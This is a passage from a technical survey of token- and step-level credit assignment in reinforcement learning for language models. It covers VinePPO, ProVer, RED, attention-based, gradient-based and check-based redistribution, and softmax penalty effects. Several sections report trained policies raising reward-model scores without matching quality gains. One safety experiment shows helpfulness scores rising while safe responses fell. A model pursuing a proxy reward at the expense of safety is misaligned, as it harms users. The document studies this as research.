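One problem was the value network's starting point. Developers often begin with a copy of the reward model, which learns to score only finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. The scores therefore rise as a response gets longer, whatever it contains. If they rise by 0.01 per token, then with λ = 0.95 a token far from the end gets about 0.2 of unearned credit. Tokens near the end get less, so training favours early tokens over late ones. The remedy was to train the value network on responses from a fixed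 policy before reinforcement learning began.

The other fault was in the value network's training targets. PPO usually computes them with the same λ as the advantages, and when λ is 0.95, the final reward has little effect on the targets for early tokens. Yuan and colleagues set λ to 1 for the value network and kept it at 0.95 for the policy.

With both changes and a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the score on AIME rose from 5.6 to 41.9 percent, compared with 35.8 for GRPO. The score still depended on the policy's λ. Values of 0.95 and 0.99 gave 41.3 and 41.9 percent, but 1 gave only 29.4. Credit from a well-prepared value network therefore improved the results, unlike in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments on short responses. But the advantage over uniform credit may be smaller than the comparison with GRPO suggests. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the improved PPO reached 48.8 percent, slightly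 below DAPO's 50 percent with uniform credit. *VAPO* (2025), a later training system for reasoning models, adopted both changes.

### Replacing the value network with fresh continuations

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024; presented at ICML 2025) checked how accurate the value network's predictions were. They stopped maths solutions after each reasoning step, had the policy finish the solution 256 times from that point, and treated the share of correct answers as the true value.

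PPO's network was within 0.05 of this value in only a minority of cases early in training and in about 65 percent at best. Its errors grew towards the end of a solution. The paper suggests this is because early steps resemble the training data and later ones vary more. The network did worst at comparing possible next steps from the same point, which is the comparison that matters most for credit. Given five such steps, it picked the best about as often as chance for most of training.

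The usual diagnostic, explained variance, had not revealed any of this. It measures the share of the variation in rewards that the network's predictions account for, and it was at a healthy 0.7 to 0.9. This is probably because much of the variation comes from differences in problem difficulty, which a network can predict well without detecting which step ruined a solution.

VinePPO keeps the rest of PPO but replaces the value network:

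1. The policy writes a solution, and a program splits it into steps, often at line breaks or punctuation.
2. At each boundary, the current policy receives the text so far and completes it nine times.
3. The average score of the nine completions is the value at that boundary.
4. Every token in a step gets the value after the step minus the value before it.

The extra completions serve only to estimate values, and the policy doesn't train on them.

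In one example, the problem gives f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x and asks for g(4). In its second step, the policy set out to find f(4) instead of the x for which f(x) = 4. That step received a credit of −0.6. Every later step, including the wrong final answer, received 0 because the solution had already gone wrong. Uniform credit would have penalised all five steps equally.

The estimates are noisy, though. Near a 50 percent chance of success, the difference between two averages of nine completions has a standard error of about 0.24. In another example, a correct step in adding fractions got a credit of −0.3, and the equally routine next step got +0.4. Sampling noise could explain these swings, or the policy may really have been more likely to make a mistake at that point. A correct step can get negative credit because credit measures the step's effect on the chance of success, which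 can fall if the step leads to a state the policy handles badly.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and two-thirds of the time with a 7-billion-parameter one. Each training step took longer (380 seconds compared with 80 for the smaller model, and 583 compared with 312 for the larger), but VinePPO needed fewer steps. It also doesn't need a value network, which saves 112 gigabytes of memory for a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose when the number of completions increased from one to three, and again from three to nine.

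VinePPO was also more accurate than GRPO and RLOO, which is the most direct evidence here that better credit within a response can improve on uniform credit. Every method had the same number of training responses, but this count excludes VinePPO's extra completions. The experiments also used maths problems whose answers a program could check. In RLHF, a reward model would have to score every completion, and any systematic error in its scores would carry over into the credit.

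### How exactly text restores the policy's state

VinePPO assumes that giving a policy its own partial solution returns it to the state it was in when it generated that text. In practice the match isn't exact. A model stores intermediate results for every token as it generates text. If the same text is fed back in, the model recomputes those results, and the software may add numbers in a different order and round them differently.

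Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, used grade-school maths problems to measure how feeding the text back into the model affects credit estimates. At tokens where the model had nearly chosen something else, he compared the results of continuing from the actual token with those of continuing from the runner-up. He did this twice from the stored results and once after feeding the text back in. In the main test, the sign of the credit (positive, negative or zero) differed between the two runs from stored results 15.1 percent of the time, compared with 33.8 percent when he fed the text back in.

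Most of these changes were between zero and a small positive or negative number. Outright reversals occurred in 3.9 percent of cases, compared with 1.1 percent for the repeated run. The errors averaged about zero, so they should do little harm to a method like VinePPO that averages over many steps. They matter more when a researcher wants to identify the few decisive tokens. Software that always adds numbers in the same order eliminated the differences.

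### Testing only the decisive segment

Most steps in a solution barely change the chance of success, so VinePPO uses most of its extra computation to estimate credits near zero. The waste is greater for agents, which are models that act over many turns by calling tools, because every continuation also has to run the tools.

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProVer, a method that therefore tests one segment per group. A second language model, the judge, gets one successful attempt at a task and can search the failed attempts in the same group. It proposes a segment of up to four turns that may have made the difference between success and failure. The software then restores the environment so that the policy can try to finish the task eight times from just before the segment and eight times from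 just after it. If the success rate is higher from after the segment, ProVer adds the increase to the credit of every token in the segment.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. In one of these successful attempts, if the policy succeeds in two of eight runs started just before the segment and six of eight started just after it, the success rate rises by 0.5 across the segment. Tokens in the segment then get 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, and the rest of the attempt stays at 0.75.

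Jung and colleagues trained Qwen models with 2 and 4 billion parameters on ALFWorld (a text-based household simulator), WebShop (a simulated shopping site) and SearchQA (questions that require searching a collection of documents). CriticSearch, one of the methods they compared, uses the same language model to judge each action but converts the judgment directly into credit. All figures are percentages.

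| Model and method | ALFWorld | WebShop | SearchQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, GRPO | 84.1 | 42.5 | 35.6 | 54.1 |
| 2B, GRPO with extra attempts | 84.1 | 39.0 | 37.8 | 53.6 |
| 2B, CriticSearch | 85.1 | 39.2 | 38.5 | 54.3 |
| 2B, ProVer | 90.8 | 47.7 | 39.8 | 59.4 |
| 4B, GRPO | 93.8 | 45.7 | 40.9 | 60.1 |
| 4B, GRPO with extra attempts | 93.3 | 44.9 | 41.2 | 59.8 |
| 4B, CriticSearch | 95.3 | 48.1 | 43.5 | 62.3 |
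| 4B, ProVer | 98.3 | 47.9 | 47.0 | 64.4 |

Giving GRPO as many extra attempts as ProVer used for its tests did not help, so the gain did not come from more sampling alone. The choice of segment also mattered. With the 4B model, ProVer scored 94.0, 42.4 and 42.8 percent on the three tasks when it tested random segments, about the same as GRPO on average. On SearchQA, 19.5 percent of random segments raised the measured success rate, compared with 62.5 percent of those the judge chose. A larger judge did no better. ProVer generated between 2 and 17 percent more text than GRPO, and its training steps took 10 percent longer on ALFWorld and 62 percent longer on SearchQA. The scores are averages over three evaluation runs, which don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

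ProVer only adds credit, and only to successful attempts. Negative results leave credit unchanged, and failed attempts keep a uniform penalty, so the good advice in the wrong-year answer is still penalized. Counting only positive results also rewards luck. If a segment makes no difference and the policy succeeds half the time, random variation between two sets of eight runs still gives the segment an average bonus of about 0.1.

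### Credit as a causal effect

A value network, nine completions and a judge's opinion can all produce a number called credit, but the numbers don't measure the same thing. In symbols, the causal definition from Zhang is

Δ = E[R(actual unit) − R(replacement) | same state before the unit, same protocol]

The unit may be a token, a segment, a tool call or a message. The researcher must specify the distribution that the replacement is drawn from. The protocol sets which policy continues after the unit, for how long, how the result is scored and how randomness is handled. If the replacement comes from the policy itself, Δ is the ordinary advantage, which VinePPO estimates. Matteson used the runner-up token as the replacement, so his numbers measure a different quantity.

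Zhang's first proposition gives conditions under which an experiment measures Δ correctly. The researcher restores the state before the unit, runs the actual unit, lets the policy finish and records the score, then repeats this from the same state with a replacement unit. If both units are possible in that state and both branches follow the same protocol, the average difference in score over many such pairs is an unbiased estimate of Δ. The reasoning is the same as for a randomised trial. Everything before the unit is identical and everything after it follows the same rules, so only the unit can cause a difference on average. Using the same random numbers in both branches can reduce noise without changing what the experiment measures.

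The second proposition concerns researchers who have only the text of past runs. Imagine an agent that can use tool 0 or tool 1. A scheduler, which never appears in the text, flips a coin to decide which tool the agent uses, and every recorded run succeeds. The records are compatible with two different worlds:

| Hidden coin | Tool used | Recorded result | Other tool's result, world A | Other tool's result, world B |
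|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | success | failure | success |
| 0 | 0 | success | success | failure |

In world A, using tool 1 instead of tool 0 turns failure into success when the coin shows 1 and makes no difference when it shows 0, so its average effect is +½. In world B, the same change makes no difference when the coin shows 1 and turns success into failure when it shows 0, so its average effect is −½. The recorded text, actions and rewards are the same in both worlds, so no method that uses only these can tell whether tool 1 helps or hurts on average, however many records it has.

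Both results apply well-known principles of causal inference and help clarify which causal claims a method can support. Restoring the state gives the strongest evidence. Records of past runs can support causal claims only if no hidden factor influenced both the choice and the result, and if both choices sometimes occurred in the same circumstances. The outputs of value networks and judges count only as predictions unless someone has checked them against restored runs, but they can still help training, as the judge in ProVer does.

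### When a response becomes a long series of tool calls

An agent's run consists of many turns, in each of which the agent acts and reads the result. Zhang puts typical runs at 5 to 20 turns on ALFWorld and WebShop, and at 20 to more than 100 on software-engineering tasks. Length alone makes per-token discounting unworkable. With γλ = 0.95, a final reward has almost no direct effect a few hundred tokens back, which may be less than one turn. Turn-PPO treats each turn as one action, so with the same setting, 36 percent of the reward's effect would remain 20 turns back. Zhang reports that Turn-PPO trained more stably than ordinary PPO and scored higher on WebShop and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

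Restoring the state is also harder for agents. A maths solution has little to restore besides its text, but an agent may have deleted a file, sent an email or changed a database, and feeding the conversation back in doesn't undo those actions. ProVer could restore states because its three tasks run in controlled environments. On the open web, a page may have changed by the time a researcher tries again. Hidden conditions of the kind in Zhang's second proposition are therefore common in agents' runs.

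GiGPO, another method that Jung and colleagues tested, compares actions that different attempts happened to take from the same environment state, so it doesn't need to restore anything. With the 4B model, it scored higher than GRPO on ALFWorld (97.0 percent) but lower on WebShop (40.9 percent). It has few actions to compare when states rarely recur.

The estimate of an action's contribution also includes the effect of the environment's reply. When a model writes a token, only the token changes, but when an agent runs a search, the expected reward afterwards depends on both the query and the results, so a sensible search can look like a mistake if the site is down. Averaging over repeated runs of the same action would separate the two effects, but ProVer doesn't repeat the segment itself and assumes that the environment would respond the same way each time. Zhang adds that a bad result may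 come from a poor decision or from a lack of information that the agent had no way to get, and that most methods don't distinguish between them. For example, opening a log file may have been the right choice even if the agent found nothing useful in it.

Because repeated runs take so much compute, researchers have returned to learned value functions for agents. AgentPRM trains one that evaluates each turn, and Zhang cites a reported eightfold gain in sample efficiency over training on labels from repeated continuations. SWEET-RL gives its value model information that the agent never sees, such as the correct answer, to make unfinished runs easier to judge. *VICT* (2026) bases credit on facts that a program can verify during training, such as whether the agent chose the right product. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it outscored GRPO by 16.1 percentage points on ALFWorld and 17.5 on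 WebShop.

Other methods, including HCAPO and C3, have a language model read the finished run and estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. This avoids running the tools again, but the estimates depend on how well the model can simulate the environment. It's also impossible to tell from a run's failure alone whether a particular turn caused it or the agent was unlucky.

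## Dividing a response's reward among its tokens

Running the policy again from many points in a response gives good estimates of credit but takes a lot of computing. Reward redistribution takes less. It splits the single score that a response has already received into separate rewards for tokens or segments. Methods usually derive the split from the reward model, for instance from how its score changes as the text grows or from which tokens influence the score most.

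### Scoring a response as it grows

A reward model normally reads a complete response and computes a score from its internal state at the last token. The same output layer can also compute a score at every earlier token, so one pass through the model gives a score for every partial response. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, use these running scores to assign credit. A token's reward is the change in the score when the token joins the text:

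rₜ = R(x, y₁ … yₜ) − R(x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Suppose a reward model gives these scores to the Eiffel Tower answer with the wrong year:

| Text added | Score afterwards | Reward for the added text |
|---|---|---|
| (prompt alone) | 0.2 | |
| Advice on tickets and queues | 0.7 | +0.5 |
| "The tower opened to the public in" | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| "1899" | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| Rest of the answer | 0.3 | +0.2 |

The rewards add up to 0.1, which is the final score of 0.3 minus the score of 0.2 for the prompt alone. The sum always equals the final score minus the prompt's score, because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. The prompt's score is the same for every response to that prompt, so subtracting it doesn't change which response is best.

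The good advice now gets a positive reward even though the answer as a whole scored badly, and most of the penalty falls on the wrong year. The method needs no extra training or human labels.

### When the best policy stays the same

Extra rewards along the way can change what a policy learns to do. A theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 identifies a kind that doesn't change which policy is best. Let Φ, called a potential, be any function of the state, which here is the prompt plus the text so far. Each time the text goes from state s to state s′, add the reward

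F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Whatever Φ is, the policy that was best before is still best.

The reason is easy to see when γ is 1. The added rewards cancel as RED's do, leaving Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. If Φ is zero for every finished response, every response to a prompt has the same amount, Φ(prompt), subtracted from its total.

RED fits this pattern. Its potential is the reward model's score for unfinished text and zero for finished text. At the last token, the original reward is added and the potential drops from the score of the preceding text to zero, so the token's reward is the change in score, as it is for earlier tokens.

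Li and colleagues also prove that this kind of shaping leaves every token's advantage unchanged if the value function is exact. Shaping subtracts Φ from the value of each state, which cancels the change in reward when the advantage is computed. RED therefore can't penalize "1899" more than PPO with an exact value function would. It can only help while the value function is inexact, by giving PPO the reward model's running score as a first guess at the value of each partial response.

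The theorem holds only if the potential depends on the text so far, not on how the response ends, and the algorithm credits each token with later rewards as well as its own. If a token's own reward were its entire credit, training would discourage a clumsy opening clause even when it led to an excellent sentence. "Best" here means best according to the reward model, including its mistakes.

The first guess may also be poor. Reward models learn from comparisons of complete responses, but a running score is useful only if it predicts how good the finished response will be. Value networks copied from reward models predicted poorly in long maths solutions, where their scores rose with length. RED would turn such a rise into a small unearned reward for every token until the value network learned to cancel it.

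### Higher scores and better answers

Li and colleagues tested RED on question answering and on summarising Reddit posts. They measured the average score the reward model gave and had GPT-4 compare each trained model with the supervised model it started from. The margins below are the percentage of these comparisons the trained model won minus the percentage it lost.

| Task and base model | Reward score, PPO | Reward score, RED | GPT-4 margin, PPO | GPT-4 margin, RED |
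|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA-7B | 1.46 | 3.48 | 2.0 | 39.0 |
| Questions, LLaMA3-8B | 3.97 | 5.63 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 4.16 | 4.50 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA-7B | 0.22 | 0.22 | 15.0 | 33.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA3-8B | 1.88 | 1.99 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 1.67 | 31.0 | 44.0 |

The reward score rose in all six cases, though only very slightly for LLaMA-7B's summaries. GPT-4's margin rose clearly in three cases and hardly changed in the other three. For LLaMA3 on questions, the reward score rose by 1.7 points with almost no change in the margin, so some of the gain in reward did not correspond to better ratings from GPT-4.

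This problem was more serious in a safety experiment that used one reward model for helpfulness and another for harm. With RLOO on LLaMA-7B, adding RED raised the helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27, but the share of safe responses fell from 44 to 37 percent. Redistribution helped the policy pursue helpfulness at the expense of safety, though it didn't create the conflict between them. In the four comparisons that used PPO, the share of safe responses rose or stayed about the same.

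RLOO's results are also hard to attribute to redistribution. If RLOO treats a response as one action, it adds up all the token rewards, and the prompt's score cancels when it compares responses to the same prompt. The advantages should then be identical with or without RED. Redistribution can have a real effect only if RLOO's advantages vary from token to token. Otherwise, the differences in results are variation between runs.

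Li and colleagues also tested how accurate the split has to be. They added random noise to each token's reward, as large as the normal variation among the rewards in the response, and adjusted the last token's reward to keep the total unchanged. RED still did better than PPO with a single final reward. They see this as evidence of robustness, but part of the benefit may also come from having rewards along the way, regardless of which tokens get them.

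### Attention weights and even spreading

An earlier experiment separated these two effects. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divided the score according to the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model computes its state at the last one. The method averages the final layer's weights over its parallel attention heads and rescales them to add up to one over the response, so a token with 5 percent of the attention gets 5 percent of the score.

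They also tested a version that spread the score evenly over the tokens, which adds no information about which tokens mattered. The table shows the average reward during training.

| Task and model | Whole reward at the end | Spread evenly | Split by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries, GPT-J 6B | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA 7B | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

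In dialogue, spreading the reward evenly across tokens produced 86 percent of the improvement. In film reviews, it worsened results, while attention-based rewards improved them. When GPT-2 had to write longer reviews, of up to 160 tokens, training with one final reward often became unstable, while every version with rewards along the way stayed stable. A likely reason is that learning for early tokens depends on an accurate value network under PPO's usual settings, and rewards along the way make values easier to predict. In the dialogue experiment, the value network's error was much lower with attention-based rewards.

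A GPT-based judge preferred the attention-trained dialogue model to the standard one 69 percent of the time. The test didn't include the version with evenly spread reward, so it can't show that attention was responsible.

Attention-based credit handles penalties poorly because attention weights are always positive, so every token's reward has the same sign as the total. If the Eiffel Tower answer scores −1, and the reward model attends strongly to both "1899" and an excellent tip about queues, both get large penalties. *SCAR* (2025) calls attention a heuristic proxy for importance. When Li and colleagues tried attention-based credit on question answering, it won 28.5 percent of GPT-4's comparisons with LLaMA-7B, while ordinary PPO won 33.5 percent.

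Chan and colleagues use the shaping theorem to argue that their method leaves the best policy unchanged. But their potential includes the score and attention weights of the finished response, so it depends on more than the text so far. The same conclusion follows more simply from the fact that the shares add up to one, so each finished response keeps the same total reward, or a fixed multiple of it.

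However, the individual updates do change. PPO credits a token only with rewards from that token onward, on the assumption that earlier rewards are already fixed. That assumption fails when the final score determines every token's share. If the score is spread evenly, a wrong year halfway through the answer also lowers the rewards of all the tokens before it, but PPO doesn't count that loss against the year. The year therefore gets about half the penalty it should, and an error at the very end gets almost none. RED avoids this problem because each of its rewards depends only on text already written.

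### Segments and reasoning steps

A single token is often hard to judge by itself, as is a half-finished clause. For example, "18" could be the start of either the right year or a wrong one. Some methods therefore assign rewards to segments, such as phrases or sentences.

*SCAR* divides the reward among segments of the response using Shapley values, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings. A segment's value is the change in score when it is added to the segments already included, averaged over every order in which the segments could be added. The values add up to the full score minus the score with no segments. Unlike RED's rewards, they don't depend on which segment came first. But the calculation needs scores for text with segments missing, and ten segments have 1,024 possible combinations, so it relies even more on the reward model scoring fragments accurately.

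Developers can also train a reward model to score segments. They can combine the segment scores into one score for the response and train the model so that this score predicts which response people preferred. The model can therefore learn from ordinary comparisons of whole responses. This avoids using a model trained only on finished text to judge unfinished text. Scores may differ systematically between the start and end of a response, so developers can normalise each segment's score according to its position. They can also spread the score over the segment's tokens. The comparisons don't identify the faulty segment, so the model has to infer it from patterns across many responses.

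For reasoning tasks, a process reward model learns from labels on individual steps to judge whether each step of a solution is correct. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes two sources of these labels. OpenAI paid people to annotate steps in maths solutions, while the Math-Shepherd method continues the solution several times from each step and labels the step with the share of continuations that reach the correct answer.

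Step rewards therefore add information about quality that a final score doesn't contain. They also don't have to add up to the final score, so the shaping theorem doesn't guarantee that adding them preserves the optimal policy. Suppose a failed solution has an advantage of −0.5, and one of its steps gets a reward of 0.8 from the process reward model. If the method adds the two, every token in that step gets an advantage of +0.3. This is useful if the step was correct, but if it only looked correct, training reinforces a mistake.

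### Tracing the score back to the tokens

Two papers from October 2026 use the reward model's gradient, which estimates how the score would change if a token's internal representation changed slightly. One backward pass through the model computes this for every token.

Wu and colleagues use it to estimate what would happen if a token lost its meaning. In the reward model, each token corresponds to a list of numbers called an embedding. Their method, P2T, estimates the effect of replacing a token's embedding e with that of a neutral padding token e₀:

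influence ≈ (gradient of the score at e) · (e − e₀)

The method takes the absolute value of each influence and converts it to a share w of the total for the reasoning step. If the process reward model gives the step a score S, each token gets a reward of S(1 + 0.5w), which is added to its usual GRPO advantage.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model and averaged its accuracy over seven benchmarks. GRPO with only a reward for the final answer reached 48.0 percent. Giving each token its step's score raised this to 50.6 percent, and redistributing that score among the step's tokens raised it to 53.8 percent. Of the 5.8-point gain, 2.6 points came from the additional judgement in the step scores and 3.2 from redistributing them.

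The 3.2 points are surprisingly large given the formula. The shares in a step add up to one, so in a 100-token step the redistributed part totals 0.5S, while the part that every token gets equally totals 100S. A control that shuffled the shares among the tokens would show whether it matters which token gets which share.

The estimate also depends on the neutral token. Using an end-of-turn token instead of the padding token lowered accuracy to 50.3 percent, slightly below the accuracy of step scores alone. The influence measures how sensitive the reward model is to one substitution, with the rest of the text held fixed, whereas a token's causal effect also includes how the policy would have continued after a different token.

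*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares each token with the alternatives the policy might have chosen. Suppose the policy gives "1889", the correct year, a probability of 0.8 and "1899" a probability of 0.2, and the reward model's gradient predicts that "1889" would score one point higher. Relative to the policy's average choice, "1889" is worth +0.2 and "1899" is worth −0.8. These values match the ideal advantages in this example, although they come from a linear estimate that leaves the rest of the response unchanged.

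The method, DATC, then estimates how the score would change if training made the sampled token more likely. If p(b) is the policy's probability for token b and C(b) is its predicted value relative to the average, the estimate for sampled token a is

d = Σ p(b) C(b) [1(b = a) − p(b)], summed over the vocabulary

where 1(b = a) is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others. (The full method also divides by the group's standard deviation.) For "1899", d is −0.256. For a word whose alternatives would all score the same, it is 0. The tokens of a response with advantage A then get weights proportional to exp(A × d / τ), where τ controls how uneven the weights are. In a penalised response A is negative, so the tokens with the lowest d get the most blame. The weights average one, and in the main experiments each stays between 0.25 and 4.

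Hu and colleagues tested the methods by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on general instructions. Seven people also chose the best of four anonymous answers to each of 120 prompts. All figures are percentages.

| Method | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | Prompts won in human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4 | 28.5 | 16.7 |
| P2T | 36.4 | 29.7 | 15.0 |
| RED | 13.2 | 22.3 | 3.3 |
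| DATC | 49.6 | 39.3 | 65.0 |
| DATC, weights shuffled | 32.6 | 27.0 | |

Randomly shuffling the weights within each response gave worse results than uniform credit, which is good evidence that the improvement depended on which tokens got the weight. Training took only 6 to 9 percent more GPU time than GRPO in the four settings tested. The benefit was smaller for a Qwen model that had already been instruction-tuned, whose AlpacaEval win rate rose from 72.8 to 73.7 percent and varied by about 1.6 points between runs.

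RED's poor result is consistent with the concern about scoring unfinished text, but the evidence is indirect. Li and colleagues developed RED for PPO and RLOO. This comparison used GRPO's training settings, which have no value network to correct misleading token rewards. P2T performed about as well as GRPO, so its gains on maths, where it had a process reward model, did not extend to general instructions.

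When DATC used only the size of the gradients and ignored their direction, its AlpacaEval win rate fell to 1.5 percent, whereas P2T worked better with sizes (53.8 percent) than with signs (52.6 percent). The DATC result may not show that the sign of a token's effect is essential, because the two methods used the sizes differently. P2T gives the most influential tokens extra reward in good steps and extra penalty in bad ones. The DATC test multiplied the sizes by the advantage, which is negative in a bad response, so the tokens with the smallest gradients received the heaviest penalties. That would probably do harm even if the sizes were informative.

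Neither method directly tests whether its marked tokens caused the final score. Hu and colleagues checked their prediction against the parameter changes from one training update in each of 100 batches. DATC's update had a larger estimated gain than GRPO's in every batch. But both estimates used the reward model's gradient, so the check supports the method's arithmetic more than its causal claims.

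### Replaying a response with and without one check

Many systems score a response with several checks. A database query, for example, may have to follow a required format, run without errors and return the right result. Each check concerns a different part of the text, so a system can also divide credit by giving each part the score from its own check.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, introduce MRTPO, which finds the tokens relevant to each check by replaying the response:

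1. The policy writes a response, and each check gives it a reward. The method compares each reward separately with those of other responses in the group.
2. Software adds the information behind every check to the prompt, such as the required format, the database's error message and the correct query.
3. The policy reads its own response again after this prompt, without writing anything new, and the software records its predicted probabilities at each token.
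4. It repeats this with one check's information removed. The tokens where the predictions change most are the ones most relevant to that check.

If q is the size of the change at a token and q̄ is its average over the response, the token's advantage for that check is multiplied by

w = 0.5 + 0.5 × q / q̄

Half the advantage is therefore spread evenly across the tokens, and the other half is divided according to their relevance. The weights average one, so the response's total credit for each check doesn't change.

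A 7-billion-parameter coding model averaged 71.6 percent accuracy on six sets of database questions when credit was spread evenly, and 73.2 percent when each check had its own weights. Shuffling the weights within each response lowered accuracy to 71.0 percent, so their positions mattered here too. With one set of weights shared by all the checks, accuracy was 72.6 percent, which suggests that separating the checks also helped. Both versions used the same rewards, so a better judge can't explain the difference.

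The speedup was much larger when a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to call software tools. After ten training steps, it produced the required format 97 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent when credit was spread evenly. The format check depends on a few tags, and uniform credit gives those tags only a small share of the reward. The two methods reached similar final accuracy. The replays made each training step take 10 to 20 percent longer.

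Zhai and colleagues also checked whether the method finds the right text. For some instructions, a program checks compliance by reading only one part of the response, so the right text is known. When a response had to end with a particular phrase and did, that phrase made up 4 percent of the tokens and got 40 percent of the relevance. Across all satisfied instructions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model assigned 27.6 percent of the relevance to the checked text, which made up 10.1 percent of the tokens. For violated instructions, the checked text got 17.7 percent of the relevance and made up 9.5 percent of the tokens.

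Penalties were therefore located less precisely than praise in that model. One reason is that a violation is often an omission. If quotation marks are missing, the relevance moves to the opening token, where the first mark should have been. But relevance shows where a piece of information changes the policy's predictions, which may not be where the error began. A wrong column in a query may result from a misunderstanding several sentences earlier in the model's reasoning.

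### Faults marked by people and critics

All these methods infer where a fault lies from a judgement or a single check result for the whole response, but people can point to the fault directly. In 2023 researchers had annotators mark good and bad spans and trained models on rewards for those spans. *SCAR* notes that this worked better than scores for whole responses. Span labels contain information that rankings leave out, but they take much more work, which Li and colleagues give as a reason to use automatic redistribution instead.

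Text2Grad, a method from 2025, trains a reward model to write a critique of a response and match each comment to the words it concerns. The method then gives those words positive or negative rewards and uses the rewards to update the policy. In the Eiffel Tower answer, a comment that the year is wrong would give "1899" a negative reward, and praise for the queue advice would give that advice a positive one.

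Of these approaches, using a critic model to mark errors in a response is the most like a teacher marking an essay. Like a teacher, the critic marks a mistake where it becomes visible, which may be well after the model made it. If a model adopts a false assumption in its second sentence and states a wrong total in its tenth, the critic may mark only the total. A critic can also misread the response or invent a fault. Because the penalty is concentrated on the marked text, correct text is then penalized heavily.

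### Concentrated and uniform penalties

Once a method has identified the responsible tokens, it can still penalise the whole response equally or put most of the penalty on those tokens, as Zhai and colleagues do. Each check depends on a few tokens, and with uniform credit the rewards for passing some checks can outweigh the penalty for a small error. Suppose a database query gets an advantage of +1 for its format, +1 for running without errors and −1.5 for returning the wrong result because it uses "≥" where it needs ">". With uniform credit, every token gets the total of +0.5, so training makes the wrong operator more likely. Concentrating each advantage on its relevant tokens gives the operator more of the −1.5 and less of the two rewards, so its total can become negative.

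*Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (He, Li and colleagues, September 2026) describes TTIQ, a method for training a model that answers questions about images, using examples without known answers. TTIQ measures how much less likely each token of an answer becomes when the image is blanked out, and again when the question is hidden. If the answer has a positive advantage, the tokens that depend on both the image and the question get more of the credit. If the advantage is negative, every token gets the same penalty.

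The different choices make sense given what each method measures. MRTPO's weights show which tokens a check concerns, whether the response passed or failed, while TTIQ's show which tokens the image and question support. An invented detail in a bad answer may depend very little on the image, so if TTIQ used the same weights for penalties, it would penalize the best-supported words most and barely penalize the invented detail.

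He and colleagues tested token-level praise with the rewards held fixed. Most of the improvement came from the rewards for whole answers, which raised average accuracy on four sets of image questions from 48.6 to 56.4 percent. Token-level praise raised it further to 57.1 percent. He and colleagues didn't test concentrating penalties, and Zhai and colleagues didn't test concentrating praise alone, so neither result shows whether concentrating penalties is better.

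Methods that concentrate a penalty still penalise the rest of the response. Under MRTPO's formula, the checked text's share of a penalty is halfway between its share of the tokens and its share of the relevance. For the violated instructions in the 7-billion-parameter model, that is about 14 percent, compared with 9.5 percent under uniform credit, so about 86 percent of the penalty still falls on other text. DATC can concentrate penalties more strongly, but nearly every token in a penalised response still gets at least a quarter of the penalty it would get under uniform credit.

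These minimum weights guard against attribution errors. If the method misses the real fault, the fault still gets some penalty, but so does every good sentence. Lowering the minimum protects more of the good text when the method is right, but lets more faults through when it is wrong. The case for concentrating the penalty is strong when a program can check the exact text, as with a misspelled tag or a wrong operator. It is much weaker for a misleading answer whose individual sentences are all true, because the fault may lie in what they imply together.

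## Where probability goes when an output is penalised

Penalising an output makes it less likely. Probabilities must add up to one, so something else becomes more likely, but the penalty carries no information about what that should be. The replacement depends on what the model already tends to write. Suppose the model writes "1899" when the correct year is 1889. A penalty on "1899" mostly fixes the mistake if 1889 is the model's second most likely year, but mostly swaps one wrong year for another if the second most likely is 1887.

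### The update for one token

A language model computes a raw score z for every token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), summed over the vocabulary

The log-probability of a token k is therefore zₖ − log Σ exp(zⱼ). Its derivative is 1 − pₖ with respect to the token's own score and −pᵢ with respect to the score of any other token i. A penalty moves every score the opposite way, by a step η that combines the learning rate with the size of the penalty:

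zₖ falls by η(1 − pₖ)

zᵢ rises by ηpᵢ, for every other token i

The other scores rise in proportion to the probability each token already had, so the most likely token gets the biggest boost.

Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and C receives a penalty with η = 1. The scores change by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.9. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its change gives 1.093, 0.405 and 0.041, and dividing by their total of 1.539 gives new probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. A gains about 11 percentage points, while C loses about 7 and B loses about 4, even though B was not penalised. B's probability falls despite its higher score because A's score rose by more, and only the differences between scores matter.

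The result depends heavily on which token gets the penalty:

| Penalised token | A (was 0.60) | B (was 0.30) | C (was 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

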